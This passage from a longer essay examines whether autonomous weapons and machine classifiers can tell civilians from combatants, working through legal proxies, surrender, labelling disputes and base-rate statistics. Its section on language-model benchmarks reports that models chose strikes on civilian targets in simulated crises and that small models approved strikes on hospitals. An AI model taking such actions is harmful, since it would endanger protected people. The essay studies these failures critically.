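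Winter thought machines might already surpass people at observation and recognition. He cited reports of sensors that detect hidden weapons and software that screens for breast cancer. He considered machines far weaker at judgement, and concluded that using autonomous weapons based on 2020 technology would be unlawful.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that such critics misunderstand the legal principle, which imposes duties on combatants. This is a fair point about who owes the duty, but a commander who uses a weapon that exercises no judgement must make those judgements himself. Winter's conclusion may also be out of date for newer machines, though his division still helps to show where a particular sign fails.

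A machine can't observe legal status, so its designers have to rely on an observable sign as a proxy for it.

The uniform is the best of these signs, since soldiers wear it partly so that others can tell them from civilians. But a person doesn't join or leave an army by changing clothes. The Russian soldiers who appeared in Crimea in 2014 without insignia, a case Winter's sources discuss, still belonged to the Russian army. Observation fails in that case because there is no insignia to see. A program can succeed at all three steps with an army doctor whose emblem is clearly visible. It may also observe and recognize the uniform of the wounded soldier behind the wall correctly, but then fail at judgement, because the uniform is evidence that he belongs to an army and he is protected for another reason.

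When fighters wear no uniforms, a machine might look for carried weapons instead. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) describes a machine that would count any heat source the size of a human body as an enemy soldier if it was within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. Sparrow suggests only that this might work in some settings, and adds that the machine would also have to identify civilians nearby.

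His rule shows how poorly a visible sign can match a person's status. It would count a guest who fires into the air at a wedding, a nurse kneeling beside a casualty whose rifle lies next to him, and a soldier who has just raised his hands and dropped his rifle at his feet, because the rifle is still within half a metre. The machine has correctly recognized a person and a firearm in all three cases, but it lacks judgement. The rule also fails to count the man who telephones target information from a restaurant.

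Age and sex are even weaker signs. Most fighters may be young men, but age and sex are not part of the legal definition of a civilian. Suppose a village contains ten male fighters and 240 other men of similar age. A rule that picked out men of military age would pick out all 250, and it would miss a woman who plants a bomb. A system viewing the village from the air might also mistake a tall fourteen-year-old boy for an adult, but the rule would have the same flaws even if recognition were perfect.

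A person's location does not settle whether they are a civilian or a combatant, even though observation can establish it to within a metre and recognition may establish that the building they are in is a house. Civilians often flee a front line, but some are too old or ill to leave, and others stay to guard a house or feed their animals. Under the protocol, a civilian population keeps its civilian character even when some individuals among it are not civilians. A soldier on leave at his mother's house remains a combatant.

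The same pattern of movement can have a military or a civilian purpose, although analysts value such patterns as evidence. Two men who stop at a road after dark, dig for ten minutes and drive away may have buried a bomb or cleared a blocked irrigation channel. A line of cars travelling close together may be a military unit or a wedding party. A better camera might settle the first case by showing the bomb, but it probably wouldn't settle the second unless someone recognized a passenger. Radio signals have a similar weakness, because a signal from a fighter's telephone gives the position of the telephone, which his brother may have borrowed.

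Defenders of proxies will answer that nobody proposes to use one sign alone. A doctor can diagnose a disease from several symptoms, none of which would be enough by itself, and a man who carries a rifle, moves in step with nine others and takes cover when a drone passes is very probably a fighter. They are right that several signs together are better evidence than one, and a system that used many of them could do much better than Sparrow's half-metre rule.

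Yet while the man's rifle, formation and use of cover are good evidence that he fights, they are poor evidence about whether he intends to surrender tonight. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects that critics of autonomous weapons treat reliability as a simple measure. The objection also applies to enthusiasts, since a system might reliably find armed men but not those among them who are hors de combat. Also, while doctors can often confirm a diagnosis later with a biopsy, further investigation may never settle whether a dead man belonged to an armed group.

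### Reading intentions

In submarine warfare, a commander can often assume that everyone within range is a combatant. But a robot operating where civilians live has to work out who is a combatant. In a 2012 book chapter, the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, one of the three researchers behind the 2006 logicist proposal, argue that this often requires the robot to attribute intentions to people. They also argue that a system without emotions could not predict people's emotions or actions from its own states, because none of those states are emotional.

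A man who runs towards a checkpoint with a bundle in his arms may be carrying an injured child or a bomb. A soldier can try to judge which by asking himself how he would run, and what he would shout, if the child were his. Guarini and Bello are surely right that an emotionless machine can't use that method, but it may be able to use others. A doctor who has never had a panic attack can learn to recognize one, and a chess program can predict an opponent's reply without wanting to win. Their argument shows that a machine would have to learn about intentions without relying on feelings of its own, but not that it can't learn about them at all.

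Their claim that status often depends on intention is harder to dismiss, although the law weakens it a little. Melzer wants soldiers to judge the aim of an act from the act itself, so the machine need not determine whether the running man is angry or afraid. It still has to determine what he is running to do, and his movements fit both explanations until somebody sees what is in the bundle.

The law refers to intention most directly in its rules on surrender. Sparrow grants, for the sake of argument, that in some settings a robot will be able to tell military targets from civilian ones very accurately. A robot would still have to detect that soldiers have dropped their weapons, left cover and put up their hands, so it must recognize what people are doing as well as what they are. The signs also differ between countries and types of unit. Infantry can raise their hands, for example, but a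 warship's crew needs some other signal.

Because the signs vary so much, Sparrow concludes that recognizing surrender means recognizing three intentions. Someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control. He intends the enemy to perceive this. He also intends to make his signal so plain that it would be negligent or unreasonable to miss it. Sparrow needs the third intention because a sincere signal is itself the surrender, much as saying "I do" at a wedding is part of getting married, and it immediately turns a lawful target into a protected person.

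The law's requirement that a soldier clearly express his intention to surrender makes some cases easier, but it leaves open who must find the signal clear. A soldier at dusk may make a gesture that any human opponent would understand but a particular robot can't detect. If poor sensors were an excuse, an army could reduce its duties by buying cheaper cameras. It seems more reasonable to ask what a competent human attacker would have noticed. A machine could then fail to meet the standard even if it responded correctly to every signal it detected.

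Feigned surrender also makes this harder. If a robot spared everyone who raised his hands, an enemy unit could raise them whenever the robot approached and resume fighting once it left. A robot that kept a record of such tricks would still have to interpret it. Suppose a unit appears to surrender, resumes firing, and then appears to surrender again. Sparrow points out that attacking the unit would be justified only if the robot could be very confident that the earlier surrender was a deliberate deception and that the unit's intentions are the same now. The soldiers may have been sincere both times and have fired in between because somebody else shot at them.

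In Winter's terms, detecting raised hands is recognition, and telling a sincere surrender from a false one is judgement. Sparrow sees no reason in principle why a sufficiently sophisticated machine could not do both, but he expected the problem to last for perhaps several decades. He based part of that forecast on the state of computer vision in 2015, when he considered robust recognition by moving systems out of reach. Five years later, Winter was more optimistic about recognition. The part of Sparrow's forecast based on feigned surrender remains more convincing, because a sharper image of someone's raised hands doesn't show whether that person will reach for a rifle when the robot leaves.

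### Armed soldiers who can do no harm

A soldier can be hors de combat without surrendering or being hurt, because the law also protects anyone who is in the enemy's power. The usual example is a prisoner. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, Umbrello and Wood argue that many more people count as being in the enemy's power, and that who counts depends on the relative strength of the two sides.

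Umbrello and Wood imagine a brigade of Coalition tanks crossing the desert in the 1991 Gulf War, far from any civilians or other friendly troops. It meets a platoon of Iraqi infantry with rifles but no visible radio and no weapon that could damage a tank. The Iraqis are healthy and have not surrendered. Umbrello and Wood argue that the Iraqis are nevertheless out of combat with respect to the tanks, because they cannot harm the tanks. If Coalition foot soldiers are travelling with the tanks, however, the Iraqis can kill some of those soldiers and so become lawful targets, even though they are more heavily outmatched than before.

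An official commentary on the protocol states that a "defenseless" adversary is hors de combat whether or not he has put down his weapons. Umbrello and Wood think the right word is "powerless". Infantry attacked by an aircraft are often defenseless against it, but they are still part of the fight if they can shoot at the troops it supports.

The same reasoning applies to an autonomous drone that flies over a company of heavily armed fighters on its way to attack an insurgent leader. The fighters are isolated in the hills and can't harm the drone, so on this account it should not attack them. If the drone is instead protecting a team of US Navy SEALs who will meet those fighters on the ground, it may attack the fighters. The fighters are the same in both cases, so no description of them, however detailed, could determine their status.

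The notation for the protected class would change from HdC(x, t) to HdC(x, y, t), meaning that x is hors de combat in relation to force y at time t. The same platoon could then be protected from one unit and a lawful target for another at the same moment. In Winter's terms, a machine may observe the platoon perfectly and recognize every rifle but still fail at judgement, because it must assess what those rifles could do to the people on its own side.

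Umbrello and Wood also compare an army that is capturing a city with one that already controls it, and mention Mosul, which the armed group ISIS had held. During the assault, enemy fighters can still harm civilians even when they cannot reach the attacking troops, so it makes sense to treat them all as part of the fight unless they are badly hurt or surrendering. Once the army controls the city, arguably everyone in it is in the army's power. Districts may change hands from day to day, so a rule based on location could be out of date within a day.

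Umbrello and Wood know that others will resist this generous reading of the law. They admit that they have no direct response to the objection that armies may lawfully attack a train carrying tanks and their crews to a distant front, although nobody aboard can yet harm anyone. They point out that the law is already inconsistent, since it protects a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in his barracks. They also say that the Iraqis need not be seen as hors de combat, and that reasonable people will disagree about when one side is in the power of the other.

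Their discussion of another train casts doubt on the desert case. They argue that the crews are out of combat if the enemy has destroyed every strong bridge between the train and the front, but add in a note that this depends on some certainty that the bridges will stay down. By the same standard, the tank commanders would need some certainty that the Iraqi platoon would not meet Coalition infantry the following week, which they could rarely have in a moving war.

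Even if the Iraqis are lawful targets, a person's status can still depend on both sides. A soldier with a shattered leg and a pistol within reach may be unable to defend himself against a tank, but he can shoot a medic who walks up to him. Whether he is "incapable of defending himself" therefore depends partly on who is approaching. The case also resembles Fuller's truck, because even though the man is plainly a soldier with a weapon, one still has to ask what the protection is for.

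Umbrello and Wood conclude that one blanket method for deciding who is hors de combat would be nonsensical, and that commanders must be able to change the standard during an operation. Their examples rule out a fixed list of signs, but not a general rule that takes the context as an input. A programmer could write that x is hors de combat in relation to y if x can harm neither y nor anyone y is protecting. Some of the facts this rule needs are easy to supply, since an army knows how thick its own armour is and which of its troops are on foot. But the program would also have to predict what harm the platoon could do to people it has not yet met, using weapons it may have hidden.

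## Learning the category from labelled examples

People can often sort things they cannot define. A child calls the right animals dogs years before she can say what a dog is. A trained classifier seems to offer machines the same ability, because it learns to sort as people do from examples they have labelled. If it could learn to recognize fighters as a villager does, nobody would need to complete the definition of a civilian, and Sharkey's complaint that the law lacks one would matter much less.

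### Fitting a boundary

The usual method is supervised learning, which Colijn and Podar (2025) describe in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* as training a model on a data set that provides the correct output, or label, for each input. Data scientists commonly split the data at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other, so that the test uses cases the model has not seen.

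For people like the man by the road, engineers might collect n photographs and label each one 1 for "fighter" or 0 for "non-combatant". They choose a function f that turns a photograph x into a score between 0 and 1 and contains many adjustable numbers, called weights (w). The training program then changes the weights to make this average as small as it can:

(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the label of photograph xᵢ, and the loss is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. The formula contains photographs and labels but no legal terms. Training moves the function's scores closer to the labels, whatever those labels are.

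Each photograph can be treated as a point in a space with very many dimensions, which the trained function divides with a boundary between "fighter" and "non-combatant". Usually many boundaries fit the same examples. Suppose every fighter in the collection carries a rifle and wears boots, while every non-combatant does neither. A boundary that depends on rifles fits perfectly, and so does one that depends on boots. Testing on the remaining photographs cannot show which one the function uses, because the same pattern runs through the whole collection. The engineers might discover the difference only when the function classifies a farmer in boots as a fighter. They can prevent this mistake by adding photographs of farmers in boots, but only if they realize that boots might matter.

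Some AI safety researchers study this problem as "concept extrapolation", which means extending a learned concept sensibly to situations unlike the ones it came from. The podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022) gives the example of a system that can recognize hot dogs and then encounters a new combination of sausage and bread. Progress on this problem would help with the boots, but less with the civilian whose AI system attacks a network for three days. Lawyers have not agreed whether he is still taking part on the second day, so there is no accepted answer for a machine to learn.

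A classifier trained on labelled examples can use thousands of small cues that nobody would think to write down. A good one would very probably do better than Sparrow's rule about firearms within half a metre.

### Jack, Jill and the violinist

Guarini, who with Bello argued that a robot would have to attribute intentions to people, has also studied what a machine learns about ethics without being given moral rules. He built the Moral Case Classifier, a small neural network (a program made of connected units whose connection strengths change during training). In each case it handles, Jack or Jill kills someone or allows someone to die. The cases draw on six possible motives and eight possible consequences. The network receives a case one phrase at a time, keeps its intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and should output 1 if the action is permissible and −1 if it is not.

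Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on another 267. Training worked far better when he supplied a verdict on each incomplete case as its phrases arrived, rather than only at the end. He then examined how the network represented all 326 cases across its 24 internal units. The permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the main axis of variation.

The network had also arranged the cases by similarity, although Guarini had given it no information about which ones were alike. He had trained it to classify letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible. He based the permissible case on Judith Jarvis Thomson's story of a kidnapped person who must stay connected to a famous violinist for nine months to keep him alive. Yet in one analysis of the results, a killing of this kind was more similar to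 the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. This might help to explain how an analogy can persuade someone to change a verdict. But the result depends on how one measures distance between cases, and Guarini acknowledges that the best measure is not always obvious.

Guarini was responding to the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who holds that moral questions have right answers but that we don't need principles to find them. Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. Guarini's earlier article, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, had already raised doubts about this. Guarini distinguishes a total standard, which has no exceptions, from a contributory standard, which only counts for or against an action. If "killing is wrong" is a contributory standard, self-defence can outweigh it. He argues that contributory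 standards describe the trained network well. In the version he uses, a consideration's importance can vary from case to case, but it always counts in the same direction.

A network trained to recognize fighters might add up the evidence, with a rifle counting towards "fighter" and a plough against. This is sensible for ordinary evidence but fits surrender badly. Suppose a uniform adds 3 points, a rifle adds 2, raised hands subtract 4, and any positive total means "fighter". An armed soldier in uniform who raises his hands still scores 1, so the network classes him as a fighter. In law, a clear surrender protects him however many signs show that he is a soldier. A larger network could learn that raised hands cancel the other signs, but it would need enough examples of armed soldiers in uniform surrendering, and these are probably rare.

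The rifle may not always support the same conclusion either. In a man's hands it suggests that he is fighting, but on the ground in front of his raised hands it suggests that he has given up. Dancy would expect this kind of reversal. Guarini could reasonably reply that these are two different considerations, but then somebody or something has to distinguish them before the weighing starts.

The network in his experiment also receives "kills" and the motive as inputs. A robot would have to work these out from what it sees, which is its hardest task. Guarini supplied the verdicts too. He takes no position on abortion, and a network trained with the opposite verdicts on the burden cases would presumably have learned those instead.

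### Teaching a concept without defining it

Kaj Sotala, then an associate at the research institute MIRI, made a more ambitious proposal in "Concept learning for safe autonomous AI", a paper for a 2015 workshop on AI and ethics. According to its abstract, advanced AI may have to act on fuzzy concepts such as well-being or rights, which nobody can define formally. The paper reviews evidence that the human brain forms its concepts with a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms, so an AI system that used similar ones might form similar concepts.

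A reader of his online announcement, *My new paper concept learning for safe autonomous AI*, was confused by an earlier abstract because it opened by describing the concepts as impossible to define rigorously and then called for a way to specify them accurately. The version on MIRI's site calls for a way to "instill" them instead. This better describes the hope behind all learning of this type, that one can teach a concept without being able to state it. The proposal led to a further project, which Kumar (2016) describes in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*. The project had a recommended grant of $20,000 to study, through a literature review and experiments, whether AI systems can learn concepts as people do.

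If Sotala's approach worked, it would have an advantage over fitting a boundary to labels, because a machine that formed its concepts as people do might also apply them to new cases as people would, and so ignore the farmer's boots. His abstract lists four challenges: the dependence of human thought on having a body, leftovers from evolution, the social nature of concepts, and the difficulty of comparing a machine's concepts with a person's.

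The social nature of concepts is the most serious of these for "non-combatant". Very few people can correct a mistake about who belongs to an armed group, whereas almost any adult can correct a child who calls a fox a dog. The ordinary concept also differs from the legal one. Many people would probably call an unarmed army cook a non-combatant, and many would be surprised that he is a lawful target while asleep. A machine that had learned the ordinary concept perfectly would misclassify the cook under the law, though this error would spare him. But popular ideas about who is an enemy can also be much broader than the law's, and a machine could learn those just as well.

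### Where the labels come from

An annotator, the person who assigns the labels, can recognize a dog in a photograph but can't reliably tell whether the man by the road is a non-combatant, because his status depends on facts the photograph doesn't show.

If the annotator labels him by appearance anyway, the classifier learns to imitate guesses. Suppose the guesses are right about nine people in ten, and the classifier reproduces them exactly. It will score 100% on a test that uses the same annotator's labels, but it will be wrong about one person in ten.

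Alternatively, the annotator might use intelligence files showing that a certain farmer has a lasting combat role in an armed group. The label may now be correct, but the photograph still shows a man ploughing, and his neighbour, who has never fought, looks much the same. The relevant difference isn't in the photographs, so the training program cannot learn it from them and may instead learn an irrelevant one, such as the colour of the farmer's tractor.

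For many people, nobody ever establishes whether they were non-combatants. Annotators can be most confident about soldiers in uniform, prisoners with identity papers and small children. A data set limited to such people would have reliable labels but few of the difficult cases, so a high score on it would be weak evidence that a classifier would work in a village full of armed farmers. If engineers add the difficult cases, they also add doubtful labels. Records of earlier attacks may not help. If an army records unidentified dead men as fighters and then uses those records as labels, its next classifier will tend to treat similar men as fighters, and attacks on them will produce more records of the same kind.

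The labels also depend on how the annotator reads the law, which can change. A lawyer who labelled photographs before the US Law of War Manual recognized the presumption of civilian status might now have to relabel many of the doubtful ones, although the people in them look the same. Colijn and Podar list changes in legal definitions and in uniforms among the causes of "model drift", in which a model becomes less accurate because the world has changed and nobody has retrained it. They conclude that the classification algorithm needs regulation more than a weapon system's outcomes do. But training the same algorithm separately on the old and the new labels produces two different classifiers, so a regulator would have to examine the labels as well.

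Engineers increasingly use vision-language models, which process both images and text, instead of human annotators. This can make labels cheap but can also introduce errors that are hard to notice. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) gave such models 200 English sentences, each containing a phrase that could be read literally or figuratively, and told them to judge only the sentence. They presented each sentence with an image of the correct reading, with an image of the opposite reading, and with no image.

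The images changed some of the answers, but not as the researchers expected, since only 37% of the labels that differed between the two images moved towards the reading the image showed. The presence of an image affected the models' labels, whatever it depicted. Overall agreement with human annotators stayed the same in all three conditions, so checking average agreement would not have revealed the problem. It affected all thirteen models, though less so the seven that had passed a test of whether they could replace human annotators. Labelling figures of speech is very different from labelling people in a war. Still, the result shows that a model can be an acceptable annotator on average and change particular labels for irrelevant reasons, which matters in a war because each label concerns a particular person.

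### Two lawyers and the same trucks

Careful human experts can also produce conflicting labels. Suppose two lawyers, Ruth and Tom, label six civilian drivers who are taking shells towards the front. They have the same accurate information about each journey. Ruth thinks a driver takes a direct part in hostilities only if he delivers to guns that are firing. Tom also counts deliveries to the depots that supply those guns. In this war, the depots are about 10 to 30 kilometres behind the guns.

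| Distance of delivery from the guns | Ruth's label | Tom's label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | Taking part | Taking part |
| 6 km | Taking part | Taking part |
| 14 km | Protected | Taking part |
| 22 km | Protected | Taking part |
| 40 km | Protected | Protected |
| 80 km | Protected | Protected |

A very simple learning program separates the two labels by distance, putting the boundary halfway between the nearest examples on either side. It learns a boundary of 10 km from Ruth's labels and 31 km from Tom's. When a new driver delivers shells 18 km from the guns, Ruth's classifier labels him as protected and Tom's labels him as taking part. Each classifier matches the labels on all six of its own examples.

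Testing on unseen cases does not show which classifier is right. Suppose Ruth and Tom label six more deliveries, at 4, 8, 16, 20, 28 and 60 km. Ruth labels the first two drivers as taking part, and Tom labels the first five that way. Each classifier matches all six of its own lawyer's labels but only three of the other's, so an army would report perfect accuracy whichever lawyer it hired.

Combining the two sets of labels doesn't solve the problem, because any boundary between 6 and 40 km conflicts with exactly two of the twelve original labels. The labels therefore give the program no basis for choosing 10 km over 31. The army could add a third lawyer and follow the majority, but then the third lawyer decides the boundary. If Ruth labelled a thousand more drivers, the program could locate her boundary very precisely, but this wouldn't show that her boundary is the legal one.

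Both lawyers are judging how directly the delivery contributes to the fighting. Neither thinks distance itself matters, but it happens to match their judgements in this war. If an army in another war kept its depots 50 km back, both classifiers would label a driver supplying one of them as protected, and Tom would disagree with the classifier trained on his labels.

Two fair points in favour of learning are that courts function even though judges disagree, and that disagreement about some drivers still leaves plenty of agreed cases, such as the ones at 2 and 80 km. But a court gives reasons, which another court can reject. With the classifier, the choice between Ruth's and Tom's reading is hidden in a number that the program calculated, so an officer who uses it may never learn that anybody made that choice.

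### Networks for the facts, rules for the verdict

A hybrid system would make that choice visible again. Neural networks detect what a camera can show, such as rifles and raised hands, and explicit rules combine these facts into a legal conclusion. Computer scientists call such systems neuro-symbolic. Hagos and Rawat (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications*, a survey supported by the US Department of Defense, give a general form for them:

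y = g(f(Σ wⱼxⱼ + b), z)

Here f is the learned part, which works on weighted inputs xⱼ plus a constant b. The term z is a rule or other knowledge that people supply, and the function g combines f and z into the output y. For the prohibition, f might return "rifle" and "raised hands", z might be the formula for the protected class, and g might be logical inference. The equation is a general template. Hagos and Rawat note that g can take very different forms, depending on the rules and on how designers connect them to the network.

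Privacy law provides a more concrete example. *PrivLEX* (Baranouskaya and Cavallaro, 2026) presents a classifier for private images. A vision-language model detects which legally defined kinds of personal data appear in an image, and a second stage uses those concepts to classify the image in a way people can interpret. The classifier didn't need training images labelled with each concept, because the vision-language model could already detect them.

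The same arrangement would have advantages for "non-combatant". Annotators are much more likely to agree about "rifle" than about "fighter". If the law changes, programmers could edit a rule instead of relabelling every photograph. After a wrongful attack, investigators could find out whether the network missed a red cross or the rule handled it incorrectly. A commander could also read the line of the program that distinguishes Ruth from Tom, and reject it.

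But privacy is a favourable subject for this method. A photograph of someone's face contains the personal data itself, so the legally relevant fact is in the image. A photograph of a man with a rifle does not contain his membership of an armed group. The formula for the protected class needs many facts of this second kind:

| Legal condition | What a network might detect | What the rule still needs |
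|---|---|---|
| Belongs to the armed forces | Uniform, insignia | Membership of people without uniforms, and whom the group's commander answers to |
| Takes a direct part in hostilities | Digging, carrying, driving | What harm the act will cause, how directly, and which side it is meant to help |
| Has surrendered | Raised hands, a dropped rifle | Whether he means to stop fighting |
| Cannot defend himself because of wounds | Blood, lack of movement | Whether he can still use a weapon |
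| Is protected as a medic | Red cross or red crescent | Whether she has committed harmful acts outside her medical role |

Other sources could supply some of the missing facts. An intelligence officer may know who commands a group, and an interpreter may hear a soldier offer to surrender. Where no such source exists, the designers can either leave the fact unknown, in which case the system applies its default, or train another network to estimate "membership" or "direct causation" from labelled examples. Training that network would again require labellers like Ruth and Tom, who would now label one condition in the formula instead of the whole category.

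A different hybrid would use a network to find comparable cases. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini 2013) argues that a network like the Moral Case Classifier cannot represent reasons explicitly or offer them to anyone, but that other processes could use its arrangement of similar cases to reason from precedent. For the man by the road, such a system might show an officer the five most similar cases on file, with the lawyers' conclusions. This resembles the way lawyers argue from earlier decisions, and the officer could see why the system had connected the cases. But if the network measured similarity from photographs, it would find people who look like the man but whose legal position might be quite different.

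### Tests on language models

Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text and can already discuss the laws of war, so they might not seem to need a special data set. Two benchmarks have examined how they apply those laws. The first, from *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), consists of 90 simulated crises, each of which begins after one fictional nation has launched a surprise attack on another. A single language model controls all six nations for 14 turns. On each turn, every nation can send messages and choose up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen are strikes, with five each against military targets, civilian targets and "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each ran 30 simulations, ten in each of three regions.

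All three models sometimes chose civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 did so at least once in 66.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in 16.7%. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 such strikes per simulation, respectively. The strikes became more common as the crises continued, occurring in an average of 2.5% of simulations per turn during the first four turns and 25.3% during the last five.

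Six nations choosing three actions on each of 14 turns can take up to 252 actions in one simulation, and a single civilian strike among them counts as a breach. Drinkall acknowledges that the list of actions, half of which are strikes, may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human baseline. The models might therefore do better or worse than officers playing the same game.

The list of actions also identifies each target. It describes the strike on a refugee camp as an attack on "a displaced-persons settlement, causing extensive civilian harm". The models didn't have to work out who was in the camp, so the benchmark tests whether they spare people whom the text has already identified as civilians. The result casts some doubt on Arkin's hope that machines without anger or fear would avoid the worst failings of soldiers, but it isn't evidence of whether the models can recognize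 a civilian.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real decisions. It tests nine models on 136 detailed scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Each model was asked for a plan of action, and two experts in military law annotated each scenario. The compliance score measures how often a model's recommendation was lawful when a legal constraint applied. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92.0%, and the other two large commercial models scored 88.5% and 85.0%. Three large open models scored between 75.6% and 82.2%, and three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31.0% and 38.5%.

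Models that mentioned the relevant constraints more often also complied more often. Li and colleagues infer that most violations came from overlooking a constraint rather than noticing one and breaking it. Prompting five of the models to reason step by step raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points, which fits that explanation. Small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected, while the best models, when they erred, tended to misjudge proportionality.

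But the scenarios usually supply the category too, so the model has to plan around people without having to work out who they are. In the published example, government troops need to reopen a supply route past a building that rebels have seized, next to a maternity hospital. An entry headed "Civilian Status" lists more than 800 wounded civilians and non-combatants sheltering in the hospital. It also includes the red cross emblems on the roof, which a drone overhead could not see because dust has hidden them. Another entry gives the number of enemy fighters.

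One part of the benchmark does approach the problem of recognition. Li and colleagues removed increasing shares of the sentences in each scenario. With 40% missing, the tactical quality score for Claude Opus 4.6's plans fell from 0.84 to 0.74, and with 60% missing, to 0.52. When information about nearby civilians was missing but troop numbers remained, models often just compared numbers, and usually did not become more cautious or ask for clarification. A system that followed the presumption in Article 50 would treat missing information about people's status as a reason to hold back. However, the scores measure tactical quality, not how often missing information led to an unlawful plan.

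All nine models also made worse plans for insurgencies than for wars between states. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of identifying combatants. They may be right, but insurgencies differ from interstate wars in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of this difficulty.

The scoring raises the same issue as the trucks. Experts in military law turned broad principles into checklists, and three language models that had also taken the test applied them by majority vote. On a sample of 27 scenarios, models using the checklists agreed with the human experts' consensus 88.9% of the time on average, compared with 71.1% when they judged without them. This is good evidence that precise criteria make labels more consistent. But Ruth and Tom could each write a precise checklist, and graders using the same checklist would agree with each other whichever one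 they used.

A comment on one answer shows how such a difference can arise. In the hospital scenario, where some of the rebels are child soldiers, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 ordered its snipers to fire only at people who were operating a weapon and posed an imminent threat, not at people who were merely carrying one. Li and colleagues call this rule "paralyzing" and expect it to cause severe losses. If everyone in the building belongs to the rebel force, they are right that the law does not require soldiers to wait for a hostile act. But some of the experts the ICRC consulted recommended much the same restraint for forces that lack intelligence about the people they face. Whether the order was a mistake or sensible caution depends on how sure the snipers can be that an armed person is a rebel, and the scenario largely settles this by describing the rebels as a known force.

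A test on images is harder because it can't rely on a written statement of who is a civilian. *SAMChat* (2025) builds such a test for places, using overhead images of surface-to-air missile sites. Its designers collected 318 images of 129 sites and added civilian scenes to check for false alarms. A large vision-language model wrote the captions, but a human expert decided which images showed military sites. The test set included 188 military images on which the large model had failed. Without the expert, many of these would probably have been labelled civilian.

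The expert could correct the model because a missile site usually stays where it is long enough for someone to compare several images and check other records. An expert who labels a photograph of the man by the road sees him at only one moment. Even if an investigator later finds that he belongs to an armed group, he may have joined it after the photograph.

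## From a confidence score to a permission

Suppose a classifier gives the man by the road a score of 0.93 for "fighter". A system built like Arkin's governor compares that number with a threshold, τ, before it accepts the premise C(m), that he may lawfully be attacked:

if score(x) ≥ τ, add C(x) to the premises

Whether the rule is good depends on how often people who score 0.93 are fighters and how much risk of killing the wrong person an attacker is allowed to take. Statistics can help answer only the first question.

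Once C(m) is among the premises, the logic treats it as certain, which can lead to false conclusions when a program combines many such premises. Suppose τ is 0.99 and the program has accepted this premise for each of 100 people, who each have a 99% chance of being a fighter, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 are fighters is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox, because it can be reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose but not that all of them will. If the program uses all 100 premises to prove that an attack on the whole group would kill no civilians, its conclusion is probably false.

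### A classifier that is right nine times in ten

In an invented example, a village has 1,000 people, 50 of whom are fighters. A classifier that correctly identifies 90% of the fighters and 90% of everyone else would flag 45 fighters and 95 other people. Only 32% of the 140 people it flags are fighters.

Bayes' rule, named after an eighteenth-century English clergyman, gives the same answer for any numbers. With F for "is a fighter":

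P(F | flag) = P(flag | F) · P(F) / [P(flag | F) · P(F) + P(flag | not F) · P(not F)]

Here P(F | flag) is the probability that a flagged person is a fighter, and P(F) is the base rate, the share of fighters in the population. People easily confuse P(F | flag) with P(flag | F), the probability that the classifier flags a fighter, which is 90% in this village. A commander looking at a flagged man needs P(F | flag).

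The same classifier does much better in a village where 200 of the 1,000 people are fighters:

| | 50 fighters | 200 fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 45 | 180 |
| Others flagged | 95 | 80 |
| Fighters missed | 5 | 20 |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters | 32% | 69% |

The program classifies 900 of the 1,000 people correctly in each village, so a buyer who asked only for its accuracy would get the same answer, 90%, for both. A program that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate in the first village.

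A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by 9, because the classifier is nine times as likely to flag a fighter as anyone else. In the first village, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 9 to 19, which is 32%. To reach 99 to 1, or 99%, a flag would have to multiply the starting odds by 1,881. If the classifier still caught 90% of the fighters, it could flag only about one in 2,090 of the others.

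A second, independent check would help a good deal. If another classifier with the same error rates examined the 140 flagged people and made its mistakes independently of the first, 81% of the people both flagged would be fighters. But two classifiers that see the same farmer with a spade on his shoulder will probably make the same mistake. Better evidence would have to come from a different kind of source, such as someone who knows him.

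### When 0.9 stops meaning nine in ten

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that 90% of the people who score 0.9 are fighters. A neural network's raw scores may not be calibrated. Engineers can check by grouping past cases by score and counting the fighters in each group, and can then adjust the scores to match.

Calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful. A program that gave everyone in the first village a score of 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't distinguish fighters from anyone else. A classifier can also be calibrated on average and miscalibrated for a particular group. Suppose 100 people score 0.9 and 90 of them are fighters, as calibration requires. If 20 of the 100 are herders who carry rifles to protect their animals from thieves, perhaps only 12 of the herders are fighters, compared with 78 of the other 80 people. The score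 then overstates the probability that a herder is a fighter, which is 0.6 rather than 0.9.

A more serious problem arises when the classifier is used in a different place. Suppose engineers calibrate it where 20% of the population are fighters. There, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a person is a fighter. The odds started at 1 to 4, so the evidence behind the score has multiplied them by 36. In a village where 5% are fighters, the camera and software work exactly as before and the same evidence still produces a score of 0.9, but the odds are now 36 to 19, a probability of 65%. Where 1% are fighters, the probability is 27%.

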